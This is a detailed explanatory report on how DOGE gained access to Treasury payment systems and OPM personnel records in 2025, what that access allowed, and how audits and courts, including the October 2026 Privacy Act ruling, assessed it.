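# DOGE's access to federal data systems and what it was taken to show about AI and executive power

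## What DOGE was and how federal decisions are normally carried out

The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) was a team that President Donald Trump created by executive order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, to modernize government software. It soon took on cutting staff and spending as well. Despite its name, it was not a cabinet department. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, was its most prominent figure for the first four months. During 2025 its members gained access to systems that pay the federal government's bills, hold its personnel files and store records on most people in the country, and they used AI tools on some of the data. Several writers on AI risk, security and technology policy came to see the episode as an early sign of how a few people could run a government through its computers, without the cooperation of the civil servants who normally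 do the work.

Whether that picture is accurate depends on details of law and computer access. Court papers and audits settle some of those details. Others come from unnamed people who spoke to reporters, and a few of the best-known claims are inferences.

### What the order created

In Executive Order 14158, published in the Federal Register as *Establishing and Implementing the President's "Department of Government Efficiency"* (2025), Trump renamed an existing technology unit, the U.S. Digital Service, as the U.S. DOGE Service. He made it a separate part of the Executive Office of the President, the group of offices that serve the president directly, and placed within it a temporary organization that was to end on 4 July 2026. One administrator, who reported to the White House chief of staff, headed both. Each agency head had thirty days to set up a DOGE team of at least four employees,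 typically a team lead, an engineer, a human resources specialist and a lawyer. The order told team leads to advise the agency head and coordinate with the DOGE Service, but gave them no power to make decisions themselves.

Section 4(b) required agency heads, "to the maximum extent consistent with law", to ensure that the DOGE Service had "full and prompt access to all unclassified agency records, software systems, and IT systems". The DOGE Service had to follow strict data protection standards. The next clause set aside any earlier executive order or regulation that hindered this access, so far as the president could amend it directly. A president cannot amend a statute by executive order, so the Privacy Act, the 1974 law on federal records about individuals, stayed in force. Much of the later litigation was about whether particular grants of access complied with it.

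The order covers only technology. The cuts came with three more orders in February 2025. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, describes what those orders added in *DOGE* (2026), an August report on the team's personnel and ethics. Agencies had to prepare large reductions in staff and consult their DOGE team leads on hiring plans. They also had to review their regulations with the teams, build a central record of every contract and grant payment, and look for contracts and grants to end or change.

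### Staff, leadership and end

GAO identified 206 people who held DOGE posts in the Executive Office of the President between 20 January 2025 and 31 January 2026, but this figure is a poor guide to the size of the team that went into agencies. It includes 127 digital services experts and consultants, who worked on things like design and engineering, and GAO could trace only four of them to a posting elsewhere. Washington Technology's *DOGE no longer has ‘centralized leadership’ under White House tech team* (2025) explains that the staff who predated DOGE mostly kept to low-profile modernization projects while the newcomers took on the cuts. The figure also excludes DOGE team members whom agencies hired directly and who never held a post in the president's office. GAO could not produce a full count because ten of the 25 agencies it asked had not supplied the information by late July 2026,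 and the Executive Office answered only some of its questions. Even if the true number was several times larger than 206, it was tiny compared with a federal civilian workforce of more than two million.

These people had reach because of where they were placed. The DOGE Service sent eight of its advisers and similar staff on loan to other agencies, including the Department of Education, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Social Security Administration (SSA), which holds identity, earnings and benefit records on nearly everyone in the United States. Some people held several posts at once, including a DOGE volunteer who also had positions at the departments of Health and Human Services, Justice, Labor and the Treasury. Three DOGE Service employees on loan to an agency later became its employees while keeping their DOGE jobs. These double posts mattered legally because the Privacy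 Act treats an agency's own employees differently from outsiders. At least 27 of the 206 were special government employees, a category for temporary staff who may work up to 130 days a year and who often keep outside business interests.

Musk was one of the 27, and his formal role was narrower than his public one. In February 2025 Joshua Fisher, a White House official who handled such appointments, told a federal court under penalty of perjury that Musk was a senior adviser to the president (Fisher, 2025, *Declaration of Joshua Fisher*). Fisher said Musk was neither the administrator nor an employee of the DOGE Service and had "no actual or formal authority to make government decisions himself". Two days later Trump publicly described Musk as the leader of the overall effort. Both statements can be true, since a person can lead in practice while others sign every formal decision. Amy Gleason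 became acting administrator on 18 February. A DOGE Service official testified that before then, a senior adviser named Steve Davis had exercised authority over hiring for the temporary organization. Russell Vought, the White House budget director, later told Congress that Davis had led the DOGE Service. Musk and Davis both left in May 2025.

The central body faded well before its charter ran out. In June 2025 Vought told lawmakers that its leadership was now "decentralized" and lay with agency heads. In November Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), was asked about DOGE's status for Reuters' *DOGE 'doesn't exist' with eight months left on its charter* (2025) and answered, "That doesn't exist." OPM, which holds records on federal employees, retirees and job applicants, had by then taken over many of DOGE's functions, according to the same report as relayed by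 Fortune (2025). Kupor soon qualified his remark, writing that DOGE lacked centralized leadership but that its principles were alive and well. The DOGE Service called the story misinformation because the executive order was still in effect. An unnamed source cited by Washington Technology put the DOGE Service at about 50 employees and the temporary organization at one or two.

In December two federal employees told Fortune (2025) that DOGE's work was continuing inside agencies. DOGE formally ended on schedule on 4 July 2026 (Mion, 2026, *DOGE website deactivates after reaching self-termination deadline*). Vought had told a hearing that week that the administration had no plans for a closing report on the team's work (Bogardus and Waldman, 2026, *DOGE self-deletes on July 4th*). But the end date applied only to the temporary organization. GAO notes that the order did not terminate the DOGE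 Service itself, and that its staff and the people in agencies could continue some of the same work.

### From a presidential decision to an action

A president who wants an agency to fund something, or to stop funding it, normally instructs the head of the agency, because Congress usually gives both the money and the legal power to act to a particular agency or official. Trump's order kept that arrangement, with a closing provision that preserves the authority the law grants to agencies and their heads. A White House adviser can pass on the president's wishes but cannot sign in the agency head's place.

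Career civil servants, who stay when administrations change, do most of the work inside the agency. Lawyers look for a statute that permits the action, budget staff check that Congress has provided money for it, and a contracting or grants officer prepares and signs the documents. Any of them can delay the action by asking which law applies or asking for the instruction in writing.

Most agencies send their payments through the Bureau of the Fiscal Service, the Treasury bureau that makes most federal payments. An agency employee called a certifying officer vouches for each payment before passing it to the Bureau. Under the U.S. Code's *Responsibilities and relief from liability of certifying officials*, the officer is responsible for the facts in the voucher, the arithmetic and the legality of the payment, and must personally repay the government if the payment was illegal. The Bureau's training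 sheet, *Legal, Proper, and Correct*, requires that the law permit the payment, that funds be available, that the documents be in order, and that the goods have been received and inspected. The name, address and amount must also be right, and the payment must not be a duplicate. If a mistake is found after certification, a Treasury office in Kansas City can revoke the payment before the money leaves.

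The U.S. Code's *Requests for decisions of the Comptroller General* lets paying and certifying officials who doubt that a payment is legal ask the head of GAO, who works for Congress, for a ruling before signing. GAO's *Responsibilities and Liabilities of Certifying Officers* (1975) held that certifying officers need not accept the view of their own agency's lawyers, and that only a GAO ruling protected them completely. The Justice Department disagreed in 1991, concluding that GAO's head could not constitutionally release these officers from liability and that a GAO ruling would not shield them. It promised instead not to sue officers who had followed the advice of their agency's general counsel. Treasury's training now follows the Justice Department's position, and the Bureau of the Fiscal Service's *Relief from Liability* directs officers with legal doubts to their general counsel, who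 works for the same agency that wants the payment made.

These liability rules guard against unlawful payments. On their own, they impose no comparable financial liability on an official who withholds a payment that is due. Other laws restrict the withholding of money that Congress has appropriated, but they do not make the certifying officer personally liable for it. A team that wants to stop payments should therefore meet less resistance at the certification stage than one that wants to spend illegally.

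Records are divided in a similar way. The agency that employs a person decides whether to dismiss them, but the personnel file is kept in a separate system, and OPM keeps data on the whole workforce. SSA holds benefit records, and the tax authorities hold tax returns. Normally, the official who decides on a payment cannot log in to the system that issues it, and the technicians who run that system have no say in who is owed money. A leader who wants something done has to persuade or command people in several places, and each of them has a chance to object.

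The law protects some of those objections. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 barred agencies from punishing an employee who refused an order that would require breaking the law. A U.S. House committee report describes this as a rejection of the older policy, "obey first, grieve later". In 2017 the Follow the Rules Act extended the protection to orders that would break a rule or regulation. Gotbaum and O'Keefe (2026) explain in *When told to break the law, must feds just follow orders?* that the protection does not cover disagreement with a policy, and that the employee's own reading of the law does not settle the matter. Bodies such as the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, make the final decision, so someone who refuses an order risks losing their job if the later ruling goes against them. Gotbaum and O'Keefe also argue that few employees know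 the protection exists, and that the administration has undermined both the Board and the Office of Special Counsel, where employees can file complaints.

In February 2026, OPM (2026) issued a final rule for a class of career posts with influence on policy. The rule changed the notice and appeal rights that people in these posts have when an agency suspends or removes them, as the Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026) explains. Their own agency, rather than the Office of Special Counsel, now enforces the ban on retaliation against them. The rule came too late to explain what officials did in the spring of 2025, but it would matter to anyone who tried something similar now.

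### Access, privacy and language models

An official's consent matters less if someone else can operate the system, which depends on that person's permissions. Read access lets a user view data or code, search records and often copy them, but not stop a payment or alter a file. Write access to data lets a user edit records, and write access to a program's code can let a user change how the system handles every record in it. News reports often said only that DOGE had "access", which leaves open what its members could do.

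The level of access is sometimes hard to establish even afterwards. GAO's *DOGE* (2026), a separate September audit of data protection, covered six agencies. Four reported that their DOGE teams had access to more than 23 systems, for purposes such as contracts, grants, personnel and finance, but gave GAO too little information to determine how far that access went. The other two, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Small Business Administration, did not respond when GAO asked which systems their teams could access.

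The Privacy Act governs how agencies store records about identifiable people, who may see them and when agencies may disclose them (Stuessy 2023, *The Privacy Act of 1974*). An agency may not disclose such a record without the person's written consent unless one of thirteen exceptions applies. One exception covers the agency's own officers and employees who need the record for their duties, so it mattered whether a DOGE member really worked for the agency and needed the data. Another covers "routine uses", which the agency must announce publicly and which must be compatible with the purpose for which it collected the information. The Act also requires agencies to have safeguards that protect the records from misuse and tampering.

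Enforcement of the Privacy Act is weaker than the duties it imposes suggest. For most violations, including unlawful disclosure, the Act itself does not authorize courts to order the agency to stop, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Privacy Act Lawsuits and the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE)*. After a disclosure, when someone else already has the data, people can sue for actual damages of at least $1,000, but only if they show that the agency acted intentionally or willfully.

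A large language model is an AI system trained on a very large body of text that can read, sort and write documents as instructed. A user might give it thousands of contract descriptions and a rule in plain English, and it would label each one far faster than a team of clerks could. Its answers can be wrong even when they are well written, and their quality depends on the instructions, the material supplied and whether anyone checks them. The model has no permissions of its own. It works on data that someone with read access has provided, and its answers change nothing until a person, or a program with write access, acts on them.

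Bypassing officials means getting a decision carried out without the consent or work of the people who would normally carry it out. This does not require AI, since a new appointee can take over a reluctant official's login, or fire the official and find someone more willing. What DOGE achieved in 2025 without officials' cooperation is therefore a separate question from how much of that was due to AI.

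## Payment systems: what access to them allowed

Of all the systems DOGE reached, Treasury's payment systems seemed to offer the most direct way around reluctant officials. Most federal money passes through them, and someone who could block payments there would not need the agreement of the agency that owed the money. In fiscal year 2025 the Bureau of the Fiscal Service made nearly 1.3 billion payments for more than 250 federal bodies. These totaled over $6 trillion, more than 88 percent of all federal payments that year, according to the Treasury Office of Inspector General's June audit, *Fiscal Service's Sensitive Payment Systems' Controls are Generally Adequate* (2026).

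### How a payment travels

A payment starts as a line in a file that the paying agency sends to the Bureau. The career official who oversees the Bureau's payment operations described the next steps to a federal court in *Affidavit of Vona Robinson* (Robinson, 2025). The file first reaches a holding area, or "landing zone", in the Payment Automation Manager (PAM), the Bureau's main program for processing payments. PAM checks the file and sends the agency a report on any payments that look improper or fraudulent, such as those to payees on a government list of people who have died.

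The agency gives its legal approval in another program, the Secure Payment System (SPS). One employee enters the payment schedule, a batch of payments that go out together, and a second employee, the certifying officer, must approve it. PAM then deducts money for certain debts that recipients owe the government, sorts the payments into groups and sends files to the Federal Reserve, which moves the money to the recipients' banks. The Central Accounting Reporting System (CARS) records the payments afterwards. Many grants instead go through the Automated Standard Application for Payments (ASAP), where an agency sets up an account for a state, university or charity, and the recipient draws money from it as needed.

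Treasury's disbursing officials check only a voucher's format, certification and arithmetic, according to a 1990 court ruling cited in *"DOGE" Access to Treasury Payment Systems Raises Serious Risks*, a paper from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a left-leaning research institute. Once an agency has certified a payment, the Bureau has to make it.

Someone with read access to PAM and SPS can see payees' names, the amounts they are paid and often their bank details. Write access would let that person do more at some points in the payment chain.

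| Point in the chain | Ordinary way to hold or stop a payment | What write access could add |
|---|---|---|
| Paying agency | The agency does not certify it | Nothing at Treasury |
| PAM landing zone | The Bureau flags the file and the agency decides | Altering or deleting the waiting file |
| SPS | The certifying officer refuses | Changing payment data, including amounts |
| PAM after certification | The agency asks for removal and a Bureau official approves | Corrupting or deleting records or, with access to the live code, changing how PAM treats every payment |
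| Federal Reserve and recipient's bank | The government tries to recover the money | Nothing at Treasury |

### Lebryk's exit and Elez's access

The New York Times reported on 31 January 2025 that David Lebryk, Treasury's top career official, was leaving after he had resisted requests for access to the payment systems. Members of Trump's transition team had made the first requests. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senators Elizabeth Warren and Ron Wyden repeated other press reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was personally involved in granting the access and played a key role in pushing Lebryk out. The declarations that Treasury officials filed in court on 11 February do not mention Lebryk's departure, so this account of it relies on press reports.

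The dispute may have been about stopping payments as well as seeing them. The Times also reported that Thomas Krause, who led DOGE's team at Treasury, had urged career staff to hold one agency's certified payments. According to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, Krause did so even after Lebryk told him he did not believe Treasury had the legal authority. On 5 February Bessent delegated the duties of Lebryk's old post, which career civil servants had held for decades, to Krause, who was still chief executive of a software company.

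The team's only other member was Marko Elez, a software engineer who had worked at Musk's companies SpaceX and X. According to the *Declaration of Thomas H. Krause* (2025), the DOGE Service recommended him and Treasury employed him from 21 January. On 26 January the Bureau began a project of four to six weeks to show the two men how payments worked from end to end. Bessent had approved it through his chief of staff. Krause told the court that the team wanted to find improper payments and to help agencies carry out the president's orders, including a pause on foreign aid.

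Gioeli (2025), the career official in charge of the Bureau's technology, stated in *Affidavit of Joseph Gioeli* that the Bureau gave Elez a laptop and copies of the source code for PAM, SPS and ASAP on 28 January. The copies were in a closed-off area, and Elez could edit them but had no way to put his changes into the live systems. He logged in to PAM on 3 February and to the SPS database on 5 February. Krause had no account of his own but had "over the shoulder" access, which meant he could ask Bureau staff to open a system and show him what was in it.

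Gioeli acknowledged that this was broader access than the Bureau had given any single person before. The Bureau logged everything Elez did on the laptop and blocked USB drives and cloud storage. But GAO's *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026), an April audit of DOGE's access at Treasury, found that the Bureau had fully implemented only five of 14 security controls. The audit does not name the two employees it discusses, but their job titles and dates match Krause and Elez. Elez never signed the Bureau's security rules or finished his security training. The Treasury Office of Inspector General checked how the Bureau had handled access for 20 users and found that staff had followed the procedures for all but one, a Treasury employee who had skipped the normal onboarding. The details again match Elez.

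### The dispute over write access

In early February Treasury's leadership described the access as "read-only". Wired, citing unnamed sources, reported that Elez had administrator privileges on PAM and SPS and could change code there. Officials conceded part of this in declarations on 11 February. Gioeli swore that on the morning of 6 February staff had discovered that Elez's account on the SPS database allowed him to write as well as read. He said Elez had used the account only once, on 5 February, in an online session that Bureau staff supervised. According to Gioeli, Elez had changed nothing and, to the best of the Bureau's knowledge, never knew he had write access.

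Both audits give different dates for the error than Gioeli did. The account had write access from 31 January until staff corrected it on 1 February, and Elez first logged in on 5 February. GAO took its dates from the account logs, which makes them more reliable than a statement written while the Bureau was still reviewing its records. The difference matters because the audits' dates mean that Elez was never in the system while he had the power to change payment data, contrary to Gioeli's version. The corrected dates also weaken the link that some readers inferred from Gioeli's statement between the error's discovery and Elez's departure. The blog emptywheel's *Marko Elez "Resigned" the Day His Write Access to Payment Systems Was Discovered* pointed out that he left Treasury on 6 February, the day Gioeli said staff had found the error. If staff had already fixed it on 1 February, his departure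 did not coincide with its discovery.

The write permission may not have been purely a mistake. GAO found that the request ticket for Elez's access had switched between read-only and read/write, and that the last entry before approval was for read/write. Treasury officials told the auditors that this had confused the administrator who set up the account. Their explanation fits the agreed plan for the project, which called for read-only access. But the officials also said the request had changed because the level of access Elez needed had changed, which suggests that someone thought, at least for a time, that he needed write access. For about a day, the account could have altered payment amounts. Neither audit reports that Elez had write access to PAM or the administrator privileges that Wired described.

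### What the investigations found

No audit or court has found that a DOGE member changed code in a live payment system or stopped a certified payment from inside one. GAO found no sign of changes to the data. The Treasury Office of Inspector General tested every payment schedule that PAM had received but not paid out between 1 December 2024 and 15 March 2025. For each schedule, it checked whether the agency had asked for its removal and whether the right Bureau official had approved the request. It reported no improper removals.

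On 2 February, Musk replied to a list of Lutheran organizations that received federal money by writing that "the DOGE team is rapidly shutting down these illegal payments". By Gioeli's account, however, Elez did not log in to a payment system until the following day, so if anyone was shutting down those payments, they were probably doing it outside the payment systems.

The evidence has gaps. Krause's over-the-shoulder viewing left no logs under his name, so the Bureau could not list what he saw, and neither he nor Elez had answered GAO's requests to talk by the time it published. GAO's findings stop at 11 April 2025, and it is still examining what happened later. But the senators' letter overstates the known access by saying it lasted more than a year, when Elez had his for nine days.

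The clearest breach of the rules came on 30 January, when Elez emailed a spreadsheet to two DOGE members at the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing. The spreadsheet listed payments to more than 350 people by the U.S. Agency for International Development (USAID), then the main foreign aid agency. He had protected the file with a password but included the password in the same email. The Bureau's software was not set up to catch such emails to other federal agencies, and staff found this one only when they examined his laptop after he had resigned. Gioeli had said in his February declaration that early checks showed no sharing of payment data "outside the U.S. Government", which was true but did not rule out sharing with DOGE staff in other agencies. Treasury disclosed the email in court in March.

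### Holding payments by other routes

The DOGE team helped build a process for holding payments before they were certified, which left the final decision to other agencies. On 20 January Trump ordered a pause in foreign development aid, which the secretary of state could waive for particular programs. About six days later, Robinson says, Treasury's leadership told the Bureau to flag every USAID file in the landing zone so that the State Department could review it. The next day the State Department decided to intercept USAID's files before they reached Treasury. Several still arrived on 4 and 5 February, with an email from USAID saying that they should go ahead, and the Bureau processed them. No more had arrived by the time of Robinson's statement, so the hold on USAID's money took place before the files reached Treasury's systems.

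On 31 January the Bureau received new instructions to look for files with any of four account codes, one belonging to the Millennium Challenge Corporation (another foreign aid agency) and three to refugee programs at the Department of Health and Human Services. Staff searched by hand at first, copied the matching files for the State Department and left the originals in the landing zone. Elez later helped to automate the work. On 7 February the process flagged four refugee files, but the State Department concluded that it had no authority over them, and the Bureau paid them the same day. On 10 February it flagged a payment by the Millennium Challenge Corporation, whose own certifying official then asked the Bureau not to process it. Robinson knew of no other payment that the review had delayed or cancelled by 11 February.

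Talking Points Memo's *DOGE Treasury Update* argued that the declarations left open the possibility that Elez could direct civil servants to make changes he could not make himself. The foreign aid review partly supports this, since Bureau staff did much of the work in a process the DOGE team had helped design. But the instructions came from Treasury's leadership, which runs the Bureau, and Krause swore that the Bureau never held back a payment that an agency had properly certified.

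In a less noticed change that may last longer, the Bureau began requiring on 15 February 2025 that every payment carry a code for the account it came from, as the DOGE team wanted. Many small, high-volume payments had previously reached PAM without one. Krause fairly presented the change as an accounting reform that answered earlier criticism from GAO. But the foreign aid review used the same kind of code to find payments, so the requirement also makes it easier to pick out any program's payments as they pass through Treasury.

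The broadest attempt to hold grants needed no access to payment software. In January 2025 the White House budget office issued a memo freezing funding across the government. Agencies authorize payments and manage recipients' accounts in ASAP, so they could carry out the freeze themselves. The budget office soon withdrew the memo, but a federal judge in Rhode Island still blocked the freeze, and an appeals court upheld that injunction in March 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Halt on White House Spending Freeze Upheld by First Circuit*, 2026). An earlier order in the same case also limited the review at Treasury. According to Robinson, from 10 February 2025 the Bureau ensured that the State Department's review did not proceed for any payments the order covered.

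### The Treasury lawsuits

On 7 February 2025, nineteen states sued over DOGE's access to the payment systems. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of New York v. Trump* covers most of what followed. On 8 February, a judge in New York barred everyone except qualified career staff from the systems and ordered the people he had excluded to destroy any copies they had made. On 21 February, Judge Jeannette Vargas issued a longer-lasting injunction that barred the DOGE team from accessing personal and confidential financial data.

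The states had also asked the court to stop the team from developing automated or manual ways to halt payments. SDNY Blog's *Judge Vargas Grants Preliminary Injunction Limiting DOGE Access to U.S. Treasury Systems* reports that Vargas refused because the harm the states had claimed was the possible disclosure of their bank details. The injunction therefore protected the states' data but not payments to them.

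The requirements for access also became easier to meet. In April Vargas allowed access for Ryan Wunderly, who had taken over Elez's role, after Treasury showed that it had vetted him and given him the training Elez had never finished. On 27 May, in *Memorandum Opinion and Order*, Vargas (2025) extended this to other DOGE team members who met similar conditions.

The government appealed in July 2025, and the states defended the injunction in their *Brief for State Appellees*, filed in March 2026. In September a New York federal judge dismissed the whole case. According to Law360's *NY Judge Dismisses States' DOGE Treasury Data Access Suit*, the judge held that DOGE's dissolution had made the claims about access moot, and that the states had not alleged that any money due to them was ultimately cancelled. In a separate case, a divided appeals court had thrown out an injunction covering Treasury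 and two other agencies in August 2025 because the challengers had not shown they were likely to win (Bloomberg Law, *Early Block on DOGE Access to Data Vacated by Appeals Court*, 2025). Neither decision settled whether Elez's access had been lawful.

### What access added to legal authority

The payment holds confirmed by documents all used powers the administration already had or claimed to have. An agency head can tell staff not to certify a payment. Bessent could order the Bureau to flag files, and he could give Lebryk's duties to someone more willing. Because Lebryk left, nobody had to find a technical way around his objection.

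Read access let a few people see payments across agencies. From the landing zone, they could search incoming files by account code and have the State Department look at a payment the same day. Without that access, the administration would have had to ask each agency which of its payments fell under the foreign aid order, and trust the answers. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities warned that even the perceived ability to block payments could pressure recipients into doing what the administration wanted. Such a threat could work regardless of a user's actual permissions, although the states' failed lawsuit suggests it would be hard to prove.

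Only write access would have let the team change or stop a payment without the agency's consent. Blocking a certified payment would still have been illegal, but the recipient would have had to notice the money was missing and sue for it. Elez's account had write access to one system for about a day, and there is no evidence that he used it. Otherwise the team depended on the Bureau's staff, who set up the accounts, ran the first searches and supervised the sessions. The automation Elez worked on replaced a manual search for four account codes, and none of the three declarations mentions AI.

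## Personnel and citizen records: who could read, copy and combine them

Government databases also hold the salaries, performance reviews and home addresses of the officers who certify payments and the technicians who process them. OPM keeps many of these records, and DOGE gained access to its systems on the evening of Trump's inauguration, eight days before Elez received his laptop at Treasury. Personnel records matter for a different reason than payments do, because they can help a leader find, pressure or replace officials who stand in the way.

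### What OPM holds and how DOGE got in

Most of the evidence comes from AFGE v. OPM, a lawsuit that two unions and several current and former federal workers brought in New York in February 2025. Judge Denise Cote heard witnesses that May and issued detailed findings in June in *Opinion and Order* (2025). Both sides agreed that OPM gave people working on DOGE's agenda access to at least fourteen systems on 20 January and soon afterwards.

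One of these systems stores employees' official personnel files, which include Social Security numbers, bank accounts, home addresses and details of relatives. Another, the Enterprise Human Resources Integration data warehouse (EHRI), collects job, payroll and training data from several dozen outside sources. Others hold performance reviews, job applications and health insurance records, and a platform called OPM Data combines information from several systems for analysis. The records cover tens of millions of people, including applicants who never got a government job. Nobody can opt out, and some systems keep the data permanently. OPM also holds security clearance files, which could expose intelligence officers working undercover. In 2015 hackers stole the agency's clearance information on more than 21 million people.

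On the evening of 20 January, OPM's technical staff received what the opinion describes as a "911-esque call" asking them to let in a "political team" of six. Three were OPM's new leaders (Charles Ezell, the acting director; Gregory Hogan, the chief information officer; and Amanda Scales, the chief of staff), and the other three were DOGE members. The usual paperwork followed more than a week later. On 27 January Ezell asked for urgent access for three more people. He wrote that OPM did not yet intend to alter the systems but "might need to move quickly" if that changed. The next day OPM gave these three people access to five systems, including the personnel files and EHRI, with permission to read and write code.

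Almost all of this was administrative access. Depending on the system, it can let someone edit or delete any record, change the program's code, give other people access and erase the logs that would reveal what happened. Hogan told the court that an administrator at OPM did not "necessarily" have the most destructive of these powers, but he did not say which users had them. Federal security rules call for "least privilege", meaning users get only the access their tasks require. Engineers who design new software can often work with anonymized data in a test copy, and administrators normally put their changes into the live system.

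Cote counted seventeen DOGE members with access, besides the three OPM leaders. Seven of them started temporary appointments at OPM after a fingerprint check but no background investigation. One was 19 and another was 21. Three of the seven confirmed that they had completed the security training only weeks after getting access. The government gave the court almost no information about the other ten, nine of whom could enter only the performance review system.

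Several of the seven worked for other agencies at the same time. One had appointments at SSA and the Department of Education, which shared him with OPM under a written agreement. Another had assignments at five other agencies, including the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and USAID, and belonged to the DOGE team at Treasury. People with several posts could hold permissions at several agencies at once, even if the agencies' databases were not connected.

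The recorded use of the access was much smaller than its scope. OPM's audit of logins up to 6 March 2025 shows that only four of the twenty people logged in to any of the systems. But this audit may be incomplete, because it omits six people's access to the hiring system that an earlier audit listed. It also doesn't cover any data that career staff fetched for DOGE, which they did at least once.

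On 6 February, the day The Washington Post reported on the access, Hogan had the DOGE engineers' access to the personnel files and EHRI removed. He wrote that "we have never needed access" to them, and OPM confirmed that none of the engineers had logged in to either. Two weeks later he told the court that none of these engineers "has access" to EHRI, without mentioning that OPM had granted and then withdrawn that access.

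### The lockout and the payroll system

At the end of January 2025 Reuters reported, citing two unnamed officials, that Musk's aides had locked career civil servants out of OPM systems holding employees' personal data. Internal emails later partly confirmed this. *Opinion and Order* recounts that career database administrators in the chief information officer's department lost their access on 20 January or shortly afterwards, and that on 6 February Hogan ordered it restored immediately. The opinion does not say who removed their access or why. These administrators were among the people best placed to notice an improper change to OPM's databases, and they were locked out for up to seventeen days while newcomers held administrative access.

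A second dispute arose at the Interior Department, which runs a payroll system for about 276,000 employees across dozens of agencies. The New York Times reported on 31 March 2025 that DOGE members had gained access to the system over the objections of senior technology staff. Career officials had warned of the risks in a memo, and the department put its chief information officer and chief information security officer on leave. Much of this account comes from unnamed sources, and it has not had the scrutiny that Cote gave to DOGE's access at OPM.

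Payroll access would be more useful for bypassing officials than access to old personnel files. Someone who could edit the payroll could stop an employee's salary before the agency had decided to dismiss or suspend them. That would be unlawful, but the employee would go without pay while challenging it. The reports do not show that DOGE did this to anyone, and the dispute at Interior ended more conventionally, with the removal of the people who objected.

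### One message to two million people

The clearest use of personnel data was to build a mailing list. Before 2025, messages to the whole federal workforce normally went through managers at each agency. Right after the inauguration, OPM built the Government-Wide Email System, which could reach some two million civilian employees directly. It needed only names and work email addresses, which career staff extracted from the personnel files and EHRI. The Revolving Door Project (2026), an advocacy group that tracks political appointees, identifies the system's manager as Riccardo Biasini, a DOGE member who had worked at several of Musk's companies.

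Test messages went out from 24 January. On 28 January employees received an email titled "Fork in the Road", which offered to let them resign and keep their pay until the end of September, in most cases without working. They could accept by replying with the word "resign". About 75,000 had done so when the offer closed in February, according to OPM. Agencies still had to sign the agreements and decide who was exempt, so they kept their legal role. But a handful of people could now write directly to every employee, and agency heads had to respond to an offer their staff had already read.

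In a second message, on 22 February, OPM asked every employee to reply with about five things they had done the previous week, and Musk wrote on X that failure to respond would count as a resignation. The FBI, the State Department and the Pentagon told their staff not to answer. Within two days OPM told agencies that replies were voluntary. OPM could email every employee, but it had no power to dismiss another agency's staff for not replying, and agency heads used their own authority to protect them. The replies also gave OPM a large body of text that, according to press reports, officials planned to have a language model read.

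OPM completed a privacy assessment of the email system only on 28 February, five weeks after the first test. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Does v. Office of Personnel Management* describes a lawsuit that employees had already filed over the missing assessment. Judge Randolph Moss refused to suspend the system while the case went on.

OPM's hiring software also became a way to apply policy. According to *Opinion and Order*, changes to the software included pop-up screens reminding users of Trump's hiring freeze. A reminder does not stop a manager from hiring, but anyone who tries to hire through the software sees it, whatever their agency. The same kind of access could have allowed a stricter change, such as blocking job postings.

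### Lists for dismissal

New federal employees usually serve a probationary period of a year or two, when they have few rights to appeal a dismissal. On 20 January Ezell gave agencies four days to send OPM a list of everyone on probation. In February agencies began dismissing thousands of them. Revolving Door Project cites a report that OPM suggested the Energy Department give "performance reasons" for the dismissals, even when the employees had strong records.

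In September 2025 the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the dismissals had started with an unlawful instruction from OPM. Its *Order on Cross-Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025) found that OPM had directed agencies to dismiss all their probationary staff except the best performers in critical jobs and those it had agreed to exempt. The court held that the means of enforcing the directive were also unlawful.

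DOGE's database access seems to have played little part in these dismissals. The agencies compiled the lists of recent hires, and their own officials sent the dismissal letters. A team with full use of EHRI could have searched it for recent hires without asking anyone, and could have checked whether an agency had left people off its list. That would have saved time and removed one chance for the agencies to object, though they mostly did as OPM told them.

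### The ruling of October 2026

On 20 October 2026 Cote decided the main questions in AFGE v. OPM by summary judgment, without a trial. She found that OPM had broken two provisions of the Privacy Act, one restricting the disclosure of records and the other requiring agencies to keep them secure and confidential, according to *Victory! Court Rules OPM Data Disclosure to DOGE Is Unlawful* (Trujillo, 2026). Trujillo is one of the plaintiffs' lawyers and works at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. The Privacy Act violations were the basis for the workers' win under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside unlawful agency decisions.

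The government had argued that OPM shared the records only with its own employees, but Cote found that the DOGE members did not need the records for their duties. SC Media's *Federal judge rules OPM access for DOGE personnel was unlawful* (2026) reports that 20 people had unjustified access, which matches the earlier count of 17 DOGE members and three OPM leaders.

Cote also rejected the government's explanation that DOGE needed the data to modernize OPM's technology. According to FedScoop's *OPM illegally shared millions of employee records with DOGE, federal judge rules* (2026), she wrote that the government had not explained why this project needed personal information when earlier ones had not. She found no support in the record that modernization had prompted the "sweeping and expedited access". Her 2025 opinion gives an example of a more careful approach from around 2020, when the U.S.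 Digital Service worked with OPM on its hiring software. Only a small team had access, and the data consisted of names and possibly email addresses.

The modernization was at least partly real. In 2023 OPM described outdated technology as a serious obstacle to its work, and in 2025 it introduced the government's first wholly digital retirement application, which it credited largely to DOGE, as FedScoop reports. Hogan testified that career staff may have extracted data for a retirement project. But a retirement project does not explain why people needed administrative access to performance reviews or health insurance records. Some DOGE members at OPM also took part in staff cuts elsewhere. A senior official at the U.S. African Development Foundation, a small aid agency, said in another case that two of them had helped dismiss its employees after DOGE first presented the work as an IT modernization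 project.

By October 2026 the government would "barely defend" the legality of the original access, Cote wrote. The quotation is reported in *Big Win for Federal Workers* (2026) by Democracy Defenders Fund, which represents the plaintiffs. The government instead argued that the case was moot, meaning there was nothing left to decide, because no remaining DOGE member had access to the data, OPM had new procedures, and DOGE's temporary organization had expired in July.

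Cote had already refused to dismiss the case on similar grounds in December 2025, reasoning that OPM could drop its new rules once the lawsuit ended (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Administration Must Face Lawsuit Over DOGE Data Access*). In October she added that DOGE's expiry had not ended the work described in the original executive order, so the same conduct could happen again. She also thought OPM had timed its improvements to match deadlines in the case.

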